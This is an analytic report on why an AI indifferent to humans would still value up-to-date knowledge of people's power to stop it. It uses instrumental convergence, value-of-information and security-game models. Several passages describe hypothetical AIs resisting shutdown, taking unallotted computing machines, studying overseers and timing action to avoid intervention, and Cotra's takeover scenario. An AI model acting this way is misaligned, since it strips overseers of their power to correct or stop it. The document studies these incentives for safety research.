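# Why an AI Indifferent to Humans Would Still Need Current Knowledge of Them

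## The claim and the kinds of knowledge it concerns

In discussions of AI risk, an indifferent AI is one whose final goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. People could still stop such an AI, for instance by switching it off, retraining it, cutting its budget or passing laws about it. This report uses "human counter-power" to mean people's ability to detect, stop, correct or defeat an AI. An AI that took no account of this power would often fail to achieve its goals, so even an indifferent AI would seem to have a practical reason to know how people monitor AI systems, how their institutions work and what they would do if something alarmed them.

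The claim sounds like common sense, but it is easy to infer too much from it. It means that the AI would have a use for knowledge about people, not that it would have a use for the people themselves.

### Final goals and what serves them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal. If someone buys a train ticket to see her grandchildren, getting the ticket is an instrumental goal and seeing them is the final one. Agents with unrelated final goals may still share many instrumental goals, since time, money and staying in existence are useful for nearly everything.

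In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this thought to machines. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His standard illustration, from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that cares only about chess. If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess, so letting that happen is a very bad choice by its own standard. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he stated the reasoning as a single conditional about chess and the off-switch.

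The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a general form and its usual name, instrumental convergence. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He includes information under cognition, because agents will tend to value many kinds of it as a means to their goals. Bostrom pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Without something like that thesis, there would be little point in discussing a very capable AI whose goals leave people out.

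Bostrom also objects to the word "drive", because it suggests an urge of the kind people feel. People fill in tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing brings trouble that would get in the way of other things. An indifferent AI would take an interest in humans for the same kind of reason.

One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to calculate decimals of pi. A finite version would be an AI whose only final goal is to finish one calculation that will take ten years on its present hardware. During that time, the owner may sell the data centre, an auditor may question the electricity use, an engineer may find a bug and replace the program, or a government may order large computing jobs to pause. The AI has no feelings about any of these people, but each of them can prevent it from finishing the calculation.

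In steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI has a final goal that gives no weight to humans.
2. Humans can affect whether the AI achieves that goal.
3. The AI is uncertain what humans will do, and what they will do changes over time.
4. Which of the AI's options best serves its goal depends, at least sometimes, on what humans will do.
5. So, leaving aside the cost of finding out, the AI can expect to do better by its own goal if it knows what humans will do, and it has to keep that knowledge up to date.

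Knowledge of people is useful to the AI only if its best option depends on what they do. Bostrom notes that, on the standard way of valuing information, information that will never change a decision is worth nothing to the agent. If the pi calculation needed only four more seconds, news about the owner or the auditor would be useless. It would also be useless to an AI whose plan works equally well however people respond, or to one that can see the shutdown coming but cannot avoid it.

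Uncertainty and change also play different roles in the argument. Knowledge of people goes out of date because they change. If they were hard to predict but never changed, the AI would only need to study them once.

### How much convergence the argument needs

Some criticisms of instrumental convergence apply here. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, described the early arguments as intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and some results of later, more rigorous work have weakened the case. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the leading defences and concludes that none establishes a thesis strong enough to show that AI systems would seek power and disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is a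 convergent goal, but doubts how much one can predict from it, since one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring without knowing its final goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal, cites the philosopher Gallow's related objection that intrinsic desires picked at random bias an agent towards certain choices but guarantee none of them.

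These objections apply mainly to the claim that an AI will seek power over people. The numbered argument requires much less. Suppose the pi calculator does not plan to resist anyone and tries to get its ten years by staying cheap and inoffensive. It would still do better if it knew what its owner finds expensive or offensive.

Tarsney's worry about final goals also applies here, however. The five steps show that knowledge of people has some value to the AI, but not how much. A faster algorithm might bring the calculation closer to completion than any amount of reading about the owner.

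An AI also won't necessarily do everything that would help it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, insists that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim and describes a case where it might fail. An AI runs an electrical grid and, against its designers' intentions, plans to supply only one of two towns. It might plan cleverly but never consider plans that involve gaining power, perhaps because training had steered it away from them. Carlsmith suspects that this would be hard to achieve in a system that understands what power would do for it, but he does not rule it out. Similarly, an AI might never look into its overseers' intentions, even where doing so would help it.

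### Three kinds of knowledge

"Knowledge of humans" lumps together things that an AI would learn in quite different ways and that go stale at very different speeds.

General knowledge of people is knowledge of lasting patterns in human psychology and social behaviour. For example, people look more closely at a machine after it has surprised them, put off unpleasant decisions, and mind being deceived more than being disappointed. An AI could learn most of this from a large library, and it would not matter much if the newest book were ten years old.

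Public institutional facts are published facts about laws, organisations, policies and procedures. For example, the data centre's terms of service might require a manager to review any job that runs longer than ninety days. The owner can change this rule, so an AI that read the terms in January may be wrong about them by June.

Undisclosed current facts concern what particular people or institutions now know, intend or are doing and have not made public. For example, an engineer on duty may have seen something odd in the logs last night and not yet decided whether to tell her manager. No library contains that fact, and it will be out of date by next week. Whether people follow published rules can also be undisclosed. The terms may require a review at ninety days that nobody has carried out since the spring.

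Current knowledge includes all the undisclosed facts and any public institutional facts that have changed since the AI last looked. It does not include general knowledge of people. The exclusion matters because people tend to think of general knowledge when someone says an AI "understands humans", and an AI could have a great deal of it while knowing nothing about the engineer and her logs.

### Three claims that come apart

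Three claims about an indifferent AI are often made together: that it needs a model of how humans behave, that it needs current information about them, and that it needs them alive or cooperative. Each sounds like a slightly stronger version of the one before, but none entails the next.

An AI can need a model of humans without needing current information about them. Perhaps all that matters for the calculation is that people shut down machines that frighten them. An AI can learn that piece of general knowledge once, and a policy of never frightening anybody may then serve it for the full ten years. Old data will be enough if real human counter-power is that uniform, which is an empirical question.

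An AI could need current information about people without needing the people themselves. A prisoner planning an escape wants this week's guard rota, not last month's, but he doesn't want there to be guards. They interest him only because they are in his way. As far as the five steps go, an indifferent AI has the same kind of interest in its overseers. Their ability to interfere gives it a reason to study them, and equally a reason to remove that ability. Bostrom argues that an AI with a goal such as calculating pi would in many situations have an instrumental reason to eliminate potential threats, and he adds in a footnote that human beings might be such threats and are certainly physical resources. He writes that the AI would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to get more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating.

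An AI's need for information about people does not by itself imply a need for living people. That conclusion requires a further premise, such as that the AI depends on human labour to keep the power stations running, or that people are worth keeping as a source of data. Either premise may be true, but neither follows from human counter-power. Needing a living being also doesn't imply needing information about it, since a tapeworm needs a living host but has no model of one.

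### Who has relied on these claims

Two of the most detailed arguments for expecting dangerous behaviour from advanced AI assume that the AI has a good model of humans. Both also involve the AI having up-to-date information, but with less discussion.

The more detailed account is *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022), in which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, largely by having people rate its work on many different difficult tasks. She argues that Alex would develop what she calls situational awareness. It would know that it is a machine learning model, and it would understand how Magma trains it and the psychology of its raters and their supervisors. Cotra places this awareness on a spectrum that runs from video-game characters through laboratory mice, dogs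 and schoolchildren. Alex would be further along it than a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking of essays.

Cotra's reasons concern how Alex would get this knowledge. Human ratings carry information about what people look for, what they fail to understand and which biases they have. Magma's staff would want Alex to understand its place in the world, because that makes it a better assistant. Alex would also do machine learning research and could learn from what it read. Cotra thinks that even if Magma censored the obvious sources, a system able to advance frontier science would work things out from less obvious ones, and that thorough censorship would destroy much of Alex's commercial value.

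Alex acquires all this knowledge through training, without having to look for it, and while in the laboratory it sees only downloaded copies of parts of the internet. But two parts of the story depend on undisclosed current facts. When Magma sets up artificial situations to tempt Alex into misbehaving, Alex benefits from estimating how likely it is to be in one. Alex also tries to take control only when it expects to succeed, which depends on what people could do about it at that moment. Cotra holds that the takeover follows whether Alex ends up wanting reward or something else entirely, so her argument covers an AI indifferent to humans.

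She openly assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this style of training scales up to systems that can do frontier research, and that developers take only basic precautions against takeover. She does not assert that the racing or the carelessness will happen. The case for situational awareness depends mostly on the scaling assumption, so it is stronger than the takeover scenario that builds on it.

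Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by definition. The systems that worry him have advanced capabilities, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and have what he calls strategic awareness. This means their models of the world represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the environment. As a rough test, such a system could describe what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off, about as well as a human could, and would use the same model to make its plans. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, fails this test because it models only the board. Carlsmith adds that training on large collections of internet text seems a poor way to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation.

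Carlsmith's standard is lower than it may look. A system could meet it with general knowledge and published facts, and still not know what would decide whether its own attempt succeeded. Similarly, a well-read outsider asked what would happen if an AI at a particular company resisted shutdown could give a sensible general answer but would get many of the details wrong. Carlsmith is also defining a class of systems, and a definition can't establish whether any real system belongs to it.

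Neither writer relies on the claim that the AI needs people alive or cooperative. In Cotra's scenario, Alex eliminates humans if necessary to defend its control, and Carlsmith fears the permanent disempowerment of humanity.

The argument's importance depends partly on how long the need lasts. An AI needs current knowledge of humans because they can oppose it, and it might outgrow that need by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no other party can prevent it from getting what it wants. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An equally secure AI might have as little further use for its knowledge of people. Tarsney finds instrumental convergence most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, the need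 could be most pressing shortly before it disappears.

These kinds of knowledge also differ in how an AI could get them for as long as it needs them. Old text may be enough for general knowledge of people, and regular reading may be enough to keep up with published rules. It is harder to learn what the engineer will do when she hasn't decided yet. An AI might have to watch her, ask her, get into her messages, or infer what she will do from things nobody thought to hide. Carlsmith warns about inference in particular, because a sophisticated system may use one source of information to deduce something strategically important that its designers never expected it to work out.

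## Decision theory: when facts about humans are worth knowing

An indifferent AI has some use for knowledge of people, but it might have far more use for a faster algorithm. Comparing the two requires a measure of what a fact is worth to an agent that hasn't yet decided what to do. Decision theorists have had such a measure since the 1960s, and in simple cases it can be calculated exactly.

### The price of a fact

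The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns a fact before deciding. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) traces this definition to a 1966 paper by Howard. The value can also be thought of as a price. UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia teaching site, gives the example of betting on a sports match. Someone who can't predict the result probably does best not to bet, whereas someone who knows it is certain to make a profit. The value of knowing the result is the most a person would pay a fortune teller to reveal it before she decides whether to bet.

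Free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. This result is called Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes to the agent, weighted by how likely each one is.

Tarsney uses the same reasoning to argue that information is a convergent instrumental goal. He describes an agent's situation by the set of lotteries open to it. Each strategy produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. An agent that accepts free information keeps every lottery it had before, because it can resolve to act the same way whatever it learns, and it may gain new ones by letting its action depend on what it learns. Tarsney proves that when one set strictly contains another, an agent with randomly generated final goals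 is more likely than not to choose the larger set.

The result assumes an idealised agent that maximises expected utility, is certain that its utilities won't change, and expects to go on maximising. It also assumes that information is free, which Tarsney concedes is almost never true. Looking things up takes time and computation, which an agent that wants computation would rather use for other things.

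Seeking information about people has a further drawback, because it can change how they behave. Tarsney's argument holds only if each action leads to the same lottery as before, averaged over everything the agent might learn. Suppose an AI looks up which engineer is on duty tonight, and she notices the query and starts to worry. Taking extra machines is now riskier, and the AI can't restore the old odds by ignoring what it learned.

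### Ten or a hundred

Suppose an agent wants only computation. It can use only the machines its owner has allotted it, which yield 10 units, or it can take more. If it takes more, it gets 100 units if nobody intervenes and 0 if somebody does. The agent believes people would intervene with probability p.

Without further information, the AI expects 10 units from keeping to its machines and 100(1 − p) from taking more. Taking more is better if p is below 0.9.

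Now suppose the AI can find out in advance, with certainty, whether people would intervene. With probability p they would, so it keeps to its machines and gets 10. With probability 1 − p they would not, so it takes more and gets 100. Its expected payoff before finding out is therefore 10p + 100(1 − p).

The value of knowing is the difference between what the agent expects with the answer and what it expects without it. For p up to 0.9, an uninformed agent would take more machines, so the value is

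10p + 100(1 − p) − 100(1 − p) = 10p.

Above 0.9, an uninformed agent would keep to its own machines, so the value is

10p + 100(1 − p) − 10 = 90(1 − p).

| Probability of intervention (p) | Expected units without knowing | Expected units with knowing | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 91 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 55 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 14.5 | 4.5 |
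| 0.99 | 10 | 10.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The information is worth nothing if people could never intervene or if they certainly would, because the agent then has nothing to find out. Its value peaks at 9 units when p is 0.9, where an uninformed agent expects its two options to turn out equally well. The agent is most uncertain about people at p = 0.5, but the information is worth only 5 units there. An uninformed agent would take the machines anyway, and knowing in advance would save it 10 units half of the time.

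At p = 0.9, an uninformed agent expects only 10 units from a prize of 100, so the gain of 9 from knowing what people would do nearly doubles its expected payoff. At p = 0.1, the same knowledge raises the expected payoff from 90 to 91, so an agent that had to use up 2 units to find out would do better to remain uninformed.

The information also affects the agent's behaviour differently on either side of the peak. When the chance of intervention is below 0.9, an uninformed agent takes the machines, and information shows it when to hold back. Above 0.9, an uninformed agent stays within its allotment, and information shows it when it could take more without people intervening. So people who nearly always intervene have a reason to hide the exceptions, while people who seldom intervene might prefer the agent to know when they would.

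Reports about people are rarely certain, and a weaker report can be worth much less. Suppose the agent can only get a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whether or not people would intervene. At p = 0.9, the forecast is for no intervention in 26% of cases. The agent then takes more machines, and it succeeds in 8% of all cases. In the other 74%, when the forecast is for intervention, it keeps to its own machines. It expects 0.08 × 100 + 0.74 × 10 = 15.4 units, so the forecast is worth 5.4.

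At p = 0.5, the same forecast is worth nothing. Even after a warning, there is a 20% chance that nobody would intervene, so taking more machines is worth 20 units, compared with 10 for keeping to the allotment. The agent would take the machines whatever the forecast. A forecast would have to be right more than 90% of the time to change that choice. Since information about people tends to become less accurate with age, it could lose all its value to this agent while still much better than a guess.

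The payoffs are invented, and real decisions usually have more than two options. But the example shows why an agent indifferent to people might care a great deal about what they will do in one situation and not at all in another.

### People in the diagram but not in the goal

One can often tell whether a fact could be worth knowing before calculating its value. Everitt and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, do this with causal influence diagrams, in which nodes represent facts, decisions and utilities, and arrows represent causal influence. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent knows that fact when it decides.

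The agent in the example needs four nodes:

- Readiness: whether people are ready to intervene if the agent takes more machines.
- Decision: whether the agent takes them.
- Intervention: whether people in fact step in.
- Computation: how many units the agent gets, which is its utility.

In the diagram, arrows run from readiness and decision to intervention, and from decision and intervention to computation. The value of the computation node is a number of units, with no term for anything that happens to people.

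To test whether readiness could be worth knowing, we add an arrow from readiness to the decision and ask whether readiness would still carry information about computation, given the agent's decision and everything else it observes. Here it would, because readiness affects intervention, which affects computation. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with a single decision, a fact can have positive value if and only if it passes this test. So people can matter to an agent's decision even though its goal doesn't include them.

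In one of their examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades. An applicant's high school affects the quality of her education, which affects her grade, so the high school passes the test. The diagram assumes that gender has no effect on grades, so gender fails the test.

Some facts about people fail the test because the agent already has information that makes them redundant. Suppose people could intervene only through an automatic lock, and the agent could read the lock's setting before deciding. The engineers' intentions would affect the agent only through that setting. The agent would therefore need current information about the lock, but once it had read the setting, it would gain nothing by also learning what the engineers intended.

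The criterion shows whether a fact can have value, but not how much. A fact that fails it is worthless whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. If a fact passes, the theorem guarantees only that some probabilities and payoffs compatible with the diagram would give it a positive value. In the 10-or-100 example, the diagram is the same when p is 0, 0.9 or 1, but the value of knowing is 0, 9 and 0 respectively. Showing that real AI systems have much to gain from knowing about people would require evidence about the actual probabilities and payoffs.

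The test also applies only to facts that don't depend on the agent's decision, since otherwise the added arrow would create a loop. This is why the diagram needs separate nodes for readiness and intervention. The agent can learn beforehand whether people are ready to step in, but not whether they will, because that depends partly on its own choice. The diagram can't represent people who watch the agent and change their plans as it acts.

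A valuable fact may have no effect on what an agent does. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken. The pilot would benefit from knowing the altitude but can't base decisions on it. The paper therefore defines a response incentive, which exists only if every optimal policy would respond to a change in the fact. This requires the fact to influence something the agent observes.

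The agent can respond to a fact without observing it directly. In the university example, Everitt and colleagues assume that race influences which high school a student attends, so a model that uses high school as an input responds to race even if nobody records students' race. Similarly, an AI with no access to an engineer's suspicions might respond to them if it notices that somebody has begun to read its logs.

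In the same diagram, the agent's decision affects whether people intervene, which affects how much computation the agent gets. By the criterion of Carey and colleagues, such a path is enough to allow a control incentive, meaning that the agent may have a reason to influence the intervention as well as to predict it.

### What a competent agent must already know

The value of information concerns what an agent would gain by learning something. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent competent at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must already have learned a predictive model of its environment. The proof does not depend on what the agent wants for its own sake, so it also applies to agents indifferent to humans.

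In this setting, the environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. One example is a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and alert her. The agent's depth n is the largest number of successive subgoals it can handle, and its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 succeeds at least 80% as often as the best one would.

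The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices between incompatible goals. Suppose an AI has to ask an operator for extra machines fifty times, and must first press one of two buttons. If it presses the left button, it succeeds if the operator approves at most k requests. If it presses the right button, it succeeds if the operator approves more than k. An agent that does well at such tasks will press right when k is low and left when k is high. The value of k at which it switches shows roughly how often it expects the operator to approve. One could repeat this for other actions and outcomes to write down the agent's model of its environment without looking inside the agent.

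If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose the operator approves half of all requests, so that P is 0.5. For an agent with a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 0, the bound is √(0.5/50), or 0.1, so the estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. At a depth of 201, the bound falls to 0.05. At a depth of 51 with a failure rate of 0.5, the bound is still only about 0.14, so even an agent that often fails must have learned a good deal.

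Richens and colleagues also recovered models from agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. They trained these agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent that only pursues goals it must reach with its next step can be optimal without its choices carrying any information about the environment's probabilities. So a system could be perfect at immediate tasks and have no model of how people respond.

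It is less clear how much of this applies to humans' power to counter the AI, because the theorem doesn't require an agent to learn about rare events. If the operator shuts the AI down in 1% of cases, the error bound for a perfect agent with a depth of 51 is about 0.02, twice the true probability. An agent that treated shutdown as impossible would be within the bound, although a rare shutdown may be the event it most needs to foresee.

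Permanent shutdown violates the theorem's assumption that the agent can get from every state to every other state by some sequence of actions, because an AI that people have switched off for good can't act. Richens and colleagues also stress that they prove the agent's behaviour encodes a model. They don't show that the agent uses it for planning.

The theorem's main limitation here is that it assumes a stationary environment, in which the probabilities never change and studying people once would be enough. It therefore supports the claim that a capable AI needs a model of people, but not that the AI has to keep the model up to date.

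Treating change as part of the environment would not get around this, because the theorem would still assume that the agent has current knowledge of people rather than prove it. The state could include the operator's mood, the month and the company's current policy, with fixed probabilities governing how these change. The agent would then have to learn how people change, but it would also need to know the operator's mood today. The theorem assumes that it does, because the agent sees the full state at every step.

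*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops that assumption and extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and observe only part of their environment. The failure rate must be below one half, and the error bound is looser, but the error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get deeper. The result holds even if all states look alike to the agent.

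The result can hold because the goals in the proof are unusual. The agent has to decide at the start which of two results is more likely. After that, it can do as well as possible by moving at random, since there is no penalty for taking too long. It needs to know the probabilities but never which state it is in, and it can achieve a goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals are stated in terms of what the agent observes, and that it might fail if speed counted. The environment in his proof is also stationary. If anything, the proof shows how well an agent can do, on some tasks, with only lasting knowledge of how its world works.

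### Where the need is weak or absent

The value of information depends on the decision an agent faces, so it is hard to say how many agents would have much use for facts about people. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow studies a related question about Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires he draws at random. He finds that she is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving her desires, and having more choices later. Bias here means only that her probability of choosing a particular option out of n is greater than 1/n. He finds no such bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement or resources.

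Gallow also points out that something can be valuable for an agent to have without being rational for it to pursue, though people often confuse the two. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, improving her own mind first would only keep you waiting.

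In the 10-or-100 example, knowing what people would do is worth at most 9 units to the agent, so it would be irrational to spend 10 on finding out, or to make enquiries likely to alarm somebody. Good's theorem establishes that free information is never bad to have. Gallow thinks such claims are easy to prove and uninteresting, since free birthday candles are instrumentally valuable in the same sense and nobody expects a superintelligence to use them. Tarsney replies that such results still have consequences for behaviour, because an agent that does better with a wider set of options may give something up or take a risk to get it. Both points seem right. The agent will give up resources or take risks for information about people, but only up to what the information is worth, and proving that this is more than zero doesn't establish how much it is.

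Gallow's randomly drawn desires weaken the claim that AIs will resist people more than they weaken the claim that AIs need to know about people. One of his examples, a Sia who wants only to end her own existence, has no reason to avoid being shut down. But if she couldn't shut herself down, she would have good reason to learn what makes people shut machines down. The argument requires that people's responses affect whether the agent gets what she wants, but those responses can help or hinder her.

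*The Veto Variable*, an unreviewed preprint by Clark, answers Gallow differently, without drawing goals at random. Let X be what an agent expects to achieve if nobody ever overrides it, v the probability that somebody does, and L the expected loss if so. The agent then expects to achieve X − vL. In the 10-or-100 example, an agent that takes more machines has X = L = 100 and v = p, which gives 100 − 100p as before. Whatever the goal, a higher chance of override lowers what the agent can expect to achieve, provided that overrides cause a loss on average and everything else stays the same.

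Clark admits that this settles only the direction of the effect, and that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". He also admits that, with all its conditions attached, the claim is nearly true by definition. That makes it a safe reply to Gallow on the narrow point about random goals, but it can't establish that the incentive is large enough to shape what an AI does.

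His conditions help show which agents have little need to know about people. The argument applies only if the goal requires the agent to keep running, so it excludes an agent that can finish quickly or start a process that no longer depends on it. Clark cites theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley on agents that will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even if they must sacrifice something to do so. More patient agents are willing to sacrifice more. An impatient agent would presumably also devote fewer resources to finding out who might press the button.

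A good enough safe alternative also reduces the need. Suppose that keeping to its own machines gives the agent s units instead of 10, with the rest of the example unchanged. The value of knowing what people would do then peaks at s(1 − s/100). If s is 50, the peak is 25, up from 9 when s was 10. But if s is 99, knowing is never worth as much as one unit, because the agent gives up almost nothing by playing safe. The peak is equally low if s is 1, because the agent then has so little to lose that it will take the machines almost regardless of what it hears.

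Advance knowledge of how people will respond is also worth nothing to the agent if their interventions are mild, because it can use trial and error instead of prediction. Suppose people who catch the agent with extra machines merely take them back, leaving it with 10 units instead of 0. It then loses nothing by trying.

Clark's other main condition is that the agent sees no benefit in human correction. This condition may fail even for an agent that is certain of its goal, since overseers might catch its mistakes. The agent may also have less reason than he assumes to care whether people change its goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is correct, an instrumentally rational agent might have little reason to find out who plans to retrain it, although it could still care who plans to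 switch it off.

The condition fails most clearly for an agent that is uncertain about its own goal. According to earlier work on the off-switch problem, which Clark accepts, such an agent prefers to defer to a human veto as long as its uncertainty is well calibrated and the humans are reasonably rational. If it expects people to stop it mainly when it is about to do the wrong thing, it can propose to take more machines and wait for people to answer. It doesn't need to predict their answer or catch them off guard. Unlike an agent that is sure it wants only computation, though, it does need people who can still judge and object.

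## Game theory: how much an adversary observes before it acts

In the 10-or-100 example, people intervened with a fixed probability. Real overseers can choose how often to intervene and how much to reveal about that choice, and they may know that something is studying them. Game theory covers situations like this, where each side's best choice depends on what the other side does.

The most useful models for this question come from work on guarding airports. The attackers in these models care about guards only as obstacles, much as an indifferent AI would care about its overseers. Researchers have used the models to work out how long an attacker should watch the guards before acting.

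### Guards who commit and attackers who watch

In 2007, Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California began applying game theory to real security problems. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) lists the results, including programs for protecting airports, putting air marshals on flights, patrolling ports and catching poachers. At Los Angeles International Airport, a program called ARMOR chose where police set up checkpoints on the approach roads and which terminals bomb-sniffing dogs patrolled.

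The police can't check every road at once, and an attacker could learn from a fixed schedule when to come. ARMOR therefore randomly chose which roads to check, using weights that reflected each target's importance.

The underlying model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before choosing a reply. In a security game, the defender commits to a policy that assigns a probability to each possible deployment of guards. The attacker learns these probabilities and then picks a target. If guards cover a target with probability c, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking it is R(1 − c) + Pc, where R is the attacker's payoff if the target is unguarded and P is its (usually negative) payoff if the target is guarded.

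The attacker has reason to believe the defender will follow its policy because the attacker can watch that policy in operation. Conitzer explains that the defender has to act every day, while the attacker can observe for a long time before acting. The defender can therefore build a reputation for choosing its actions with particular probabilities.

### When to stop watching

In the standard model, the attacker learns the policy exactly. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) points out that surveillance is costly and risky, and delays the attack. In the paper's model, the attacker makes a fixed number of observations, updates its beliefs and then attacks.

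In one of their examples, a single guard protects one of three targets at a time, and the attacker makes five observations. It sees the guard twice at target 1, twice at target 2 and once at target 3. If it began with no reason to favour any policy over another, its estimate of the chance of finding the guard at a given target is

(times seen there + 1) / (observations + number of targets).

This gives 3/8 for targets 1 and 2, and 2/8 for target 3. If the three are equally attractive, the attacker attacks target 3.

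An and colleagues show that the defender never does better when the attacker makes more observations. They also find that a defender who plans for a partly informed attacker can do much better than one who assumes the attacker knows everything.

A year later, An, Brown and colleagues let the attacker decide for itself when it had seen enough. In *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (2013), each observation has a fixed cost λ, which stands for the disadvantages of delay, such as a higher chance of capture. After each observation, the attacker compares attacking its best target now with paying for another look. If o is its record of observations so far, the value of its position is

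V(o) = max{ W(o), Σ Pr(A | o) · V(o + A) }.

W(o) is the payoff the attacker expects from attacking now, minus the penalty for watching so far. The sum is the payoff it expects from watching again, averaged over the deployments A it might see next. The attacker stops watching and attacks as soon as W(o) is at least as large as the sum.

An example with two gates and one guard shows how early this can happen. Suppose the attacker gets 10 for attacking the unguarded gate and −10 for attacking the guarded one. Before watching, it thinks the gates are equally safe, so its expected payoff is 0. If it then sees the guard at the north gate, it puts the chance of finding him there next time at 2/3. Its expected payoff from attacking the south gate is now 10 × 2/3 − 10 × 1/3, or about 3.3.

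If the attacker looks a second time and sees the guard at the north gate again, it becomes more confident but still chooses the south gate. If it sees him at the south gate, it again considers the gates equally safe. Its expected payoff, averaged over both cases, is still 3.3, so it gains nothing from the second look unless that leads to a third. If each look reduces the payoff by 1, the attacker does best to stop after one, even though it still sees a one-in-three chance of meeting the guard.

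The attacker could also be wrong about its odds. If the guard tosses a fair coin every day to choose a gate, the real chance of meeting him is one in two, and watching for longer would only show that neither gate is safer.

An and colleagues prove that a rational attacker always stops after a limited number of observations, because each new observation can change its estimate less than the one before. Let M be the largest difference, over all targets, between the attacker's payoff without a guard and its payoff with one. If there are N possible deployments and the attacker has no initial bias among them, then after τ observations, one more can raise its expected payoff from an immediate attack by at most M/(N + τ + 1). This limit falls as τ grows, but each observation reduces the attacker's payoff by the same amount, λ. Once the limit is below λ, observing again is never worthwhile.

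If M is 14, N is 5 and λ is 0.4, for example, the attacker makes at most 30 observations before it acts. Halving λ raises this maximum to 65. An attacker that starts with firm beliefs about the policy stops observing sooner, because each observation changes those beliefs less.

The tests in the 2013 paper used randomly generated games with five targets, one guard, and payoffs between −10 and 10. With an observation cost of 0.4, the maximum number of observations averaged 30, though the attacker can stop well before that. Reducing the observation cost from 0.6 to 0.2 raised the attacker's expected payoff by only about 0.2.

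The defender did best with a policy designed for an attacker that chooses when to stop observing. A policy that assumed a fixed number of observations did worse, and one that assumed the attacker had full knowledge did worse still. This ranking held even when the defender overestimated the attacker's costs.

### Knowing the policy and knowing today's deployment

The attacker in these models learns how often each target has a guard, but not where the guards are today. A defender might not mind if an attacker knows these frequencies, but leaks about the guards' current positions can be very damaging.

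*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives a simple example, not itself about security, in which a player gains by committing publicly to a strategy. She earns 1 if both sides choose at the same time, but 2.5 if she first commits to choosing between her two options at random with equal odds, because this changes her opponent's best reply. More generally, a player who can commit in this way does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. This assumes that an opponent with several equally good replies picks the one that is best for her.

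The defender may not know whether anyone is watching, however. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also be assigned to any part of that set, the best policy for a defender under observation is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. She then loses nothing by assuming that the attacker knows her policy. The airport checkpoints satisfy this condition on schedules because each covers one target. An air marshal's schedules may violate it because he has to fly back after flying out.

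In experiments with games that violated the condition, the two kinds of policy still nearly always coincided. They often differed when the attacker could hit several targets at once. In those games, the best policy against an attacker who is watching may not be a good response to one who isn't.

Korzhyk and colleagues also note that an attacker who has seen the policy doesn't need to know what the defender wants, because it can choose the best target from the policy's probabilities alone. An attacker who can't see the policy has to work out what the defender would do, which requires knowing her preferences. So an adversary may be able to do without knowing people's motives, but only where it can observe their behaviour.

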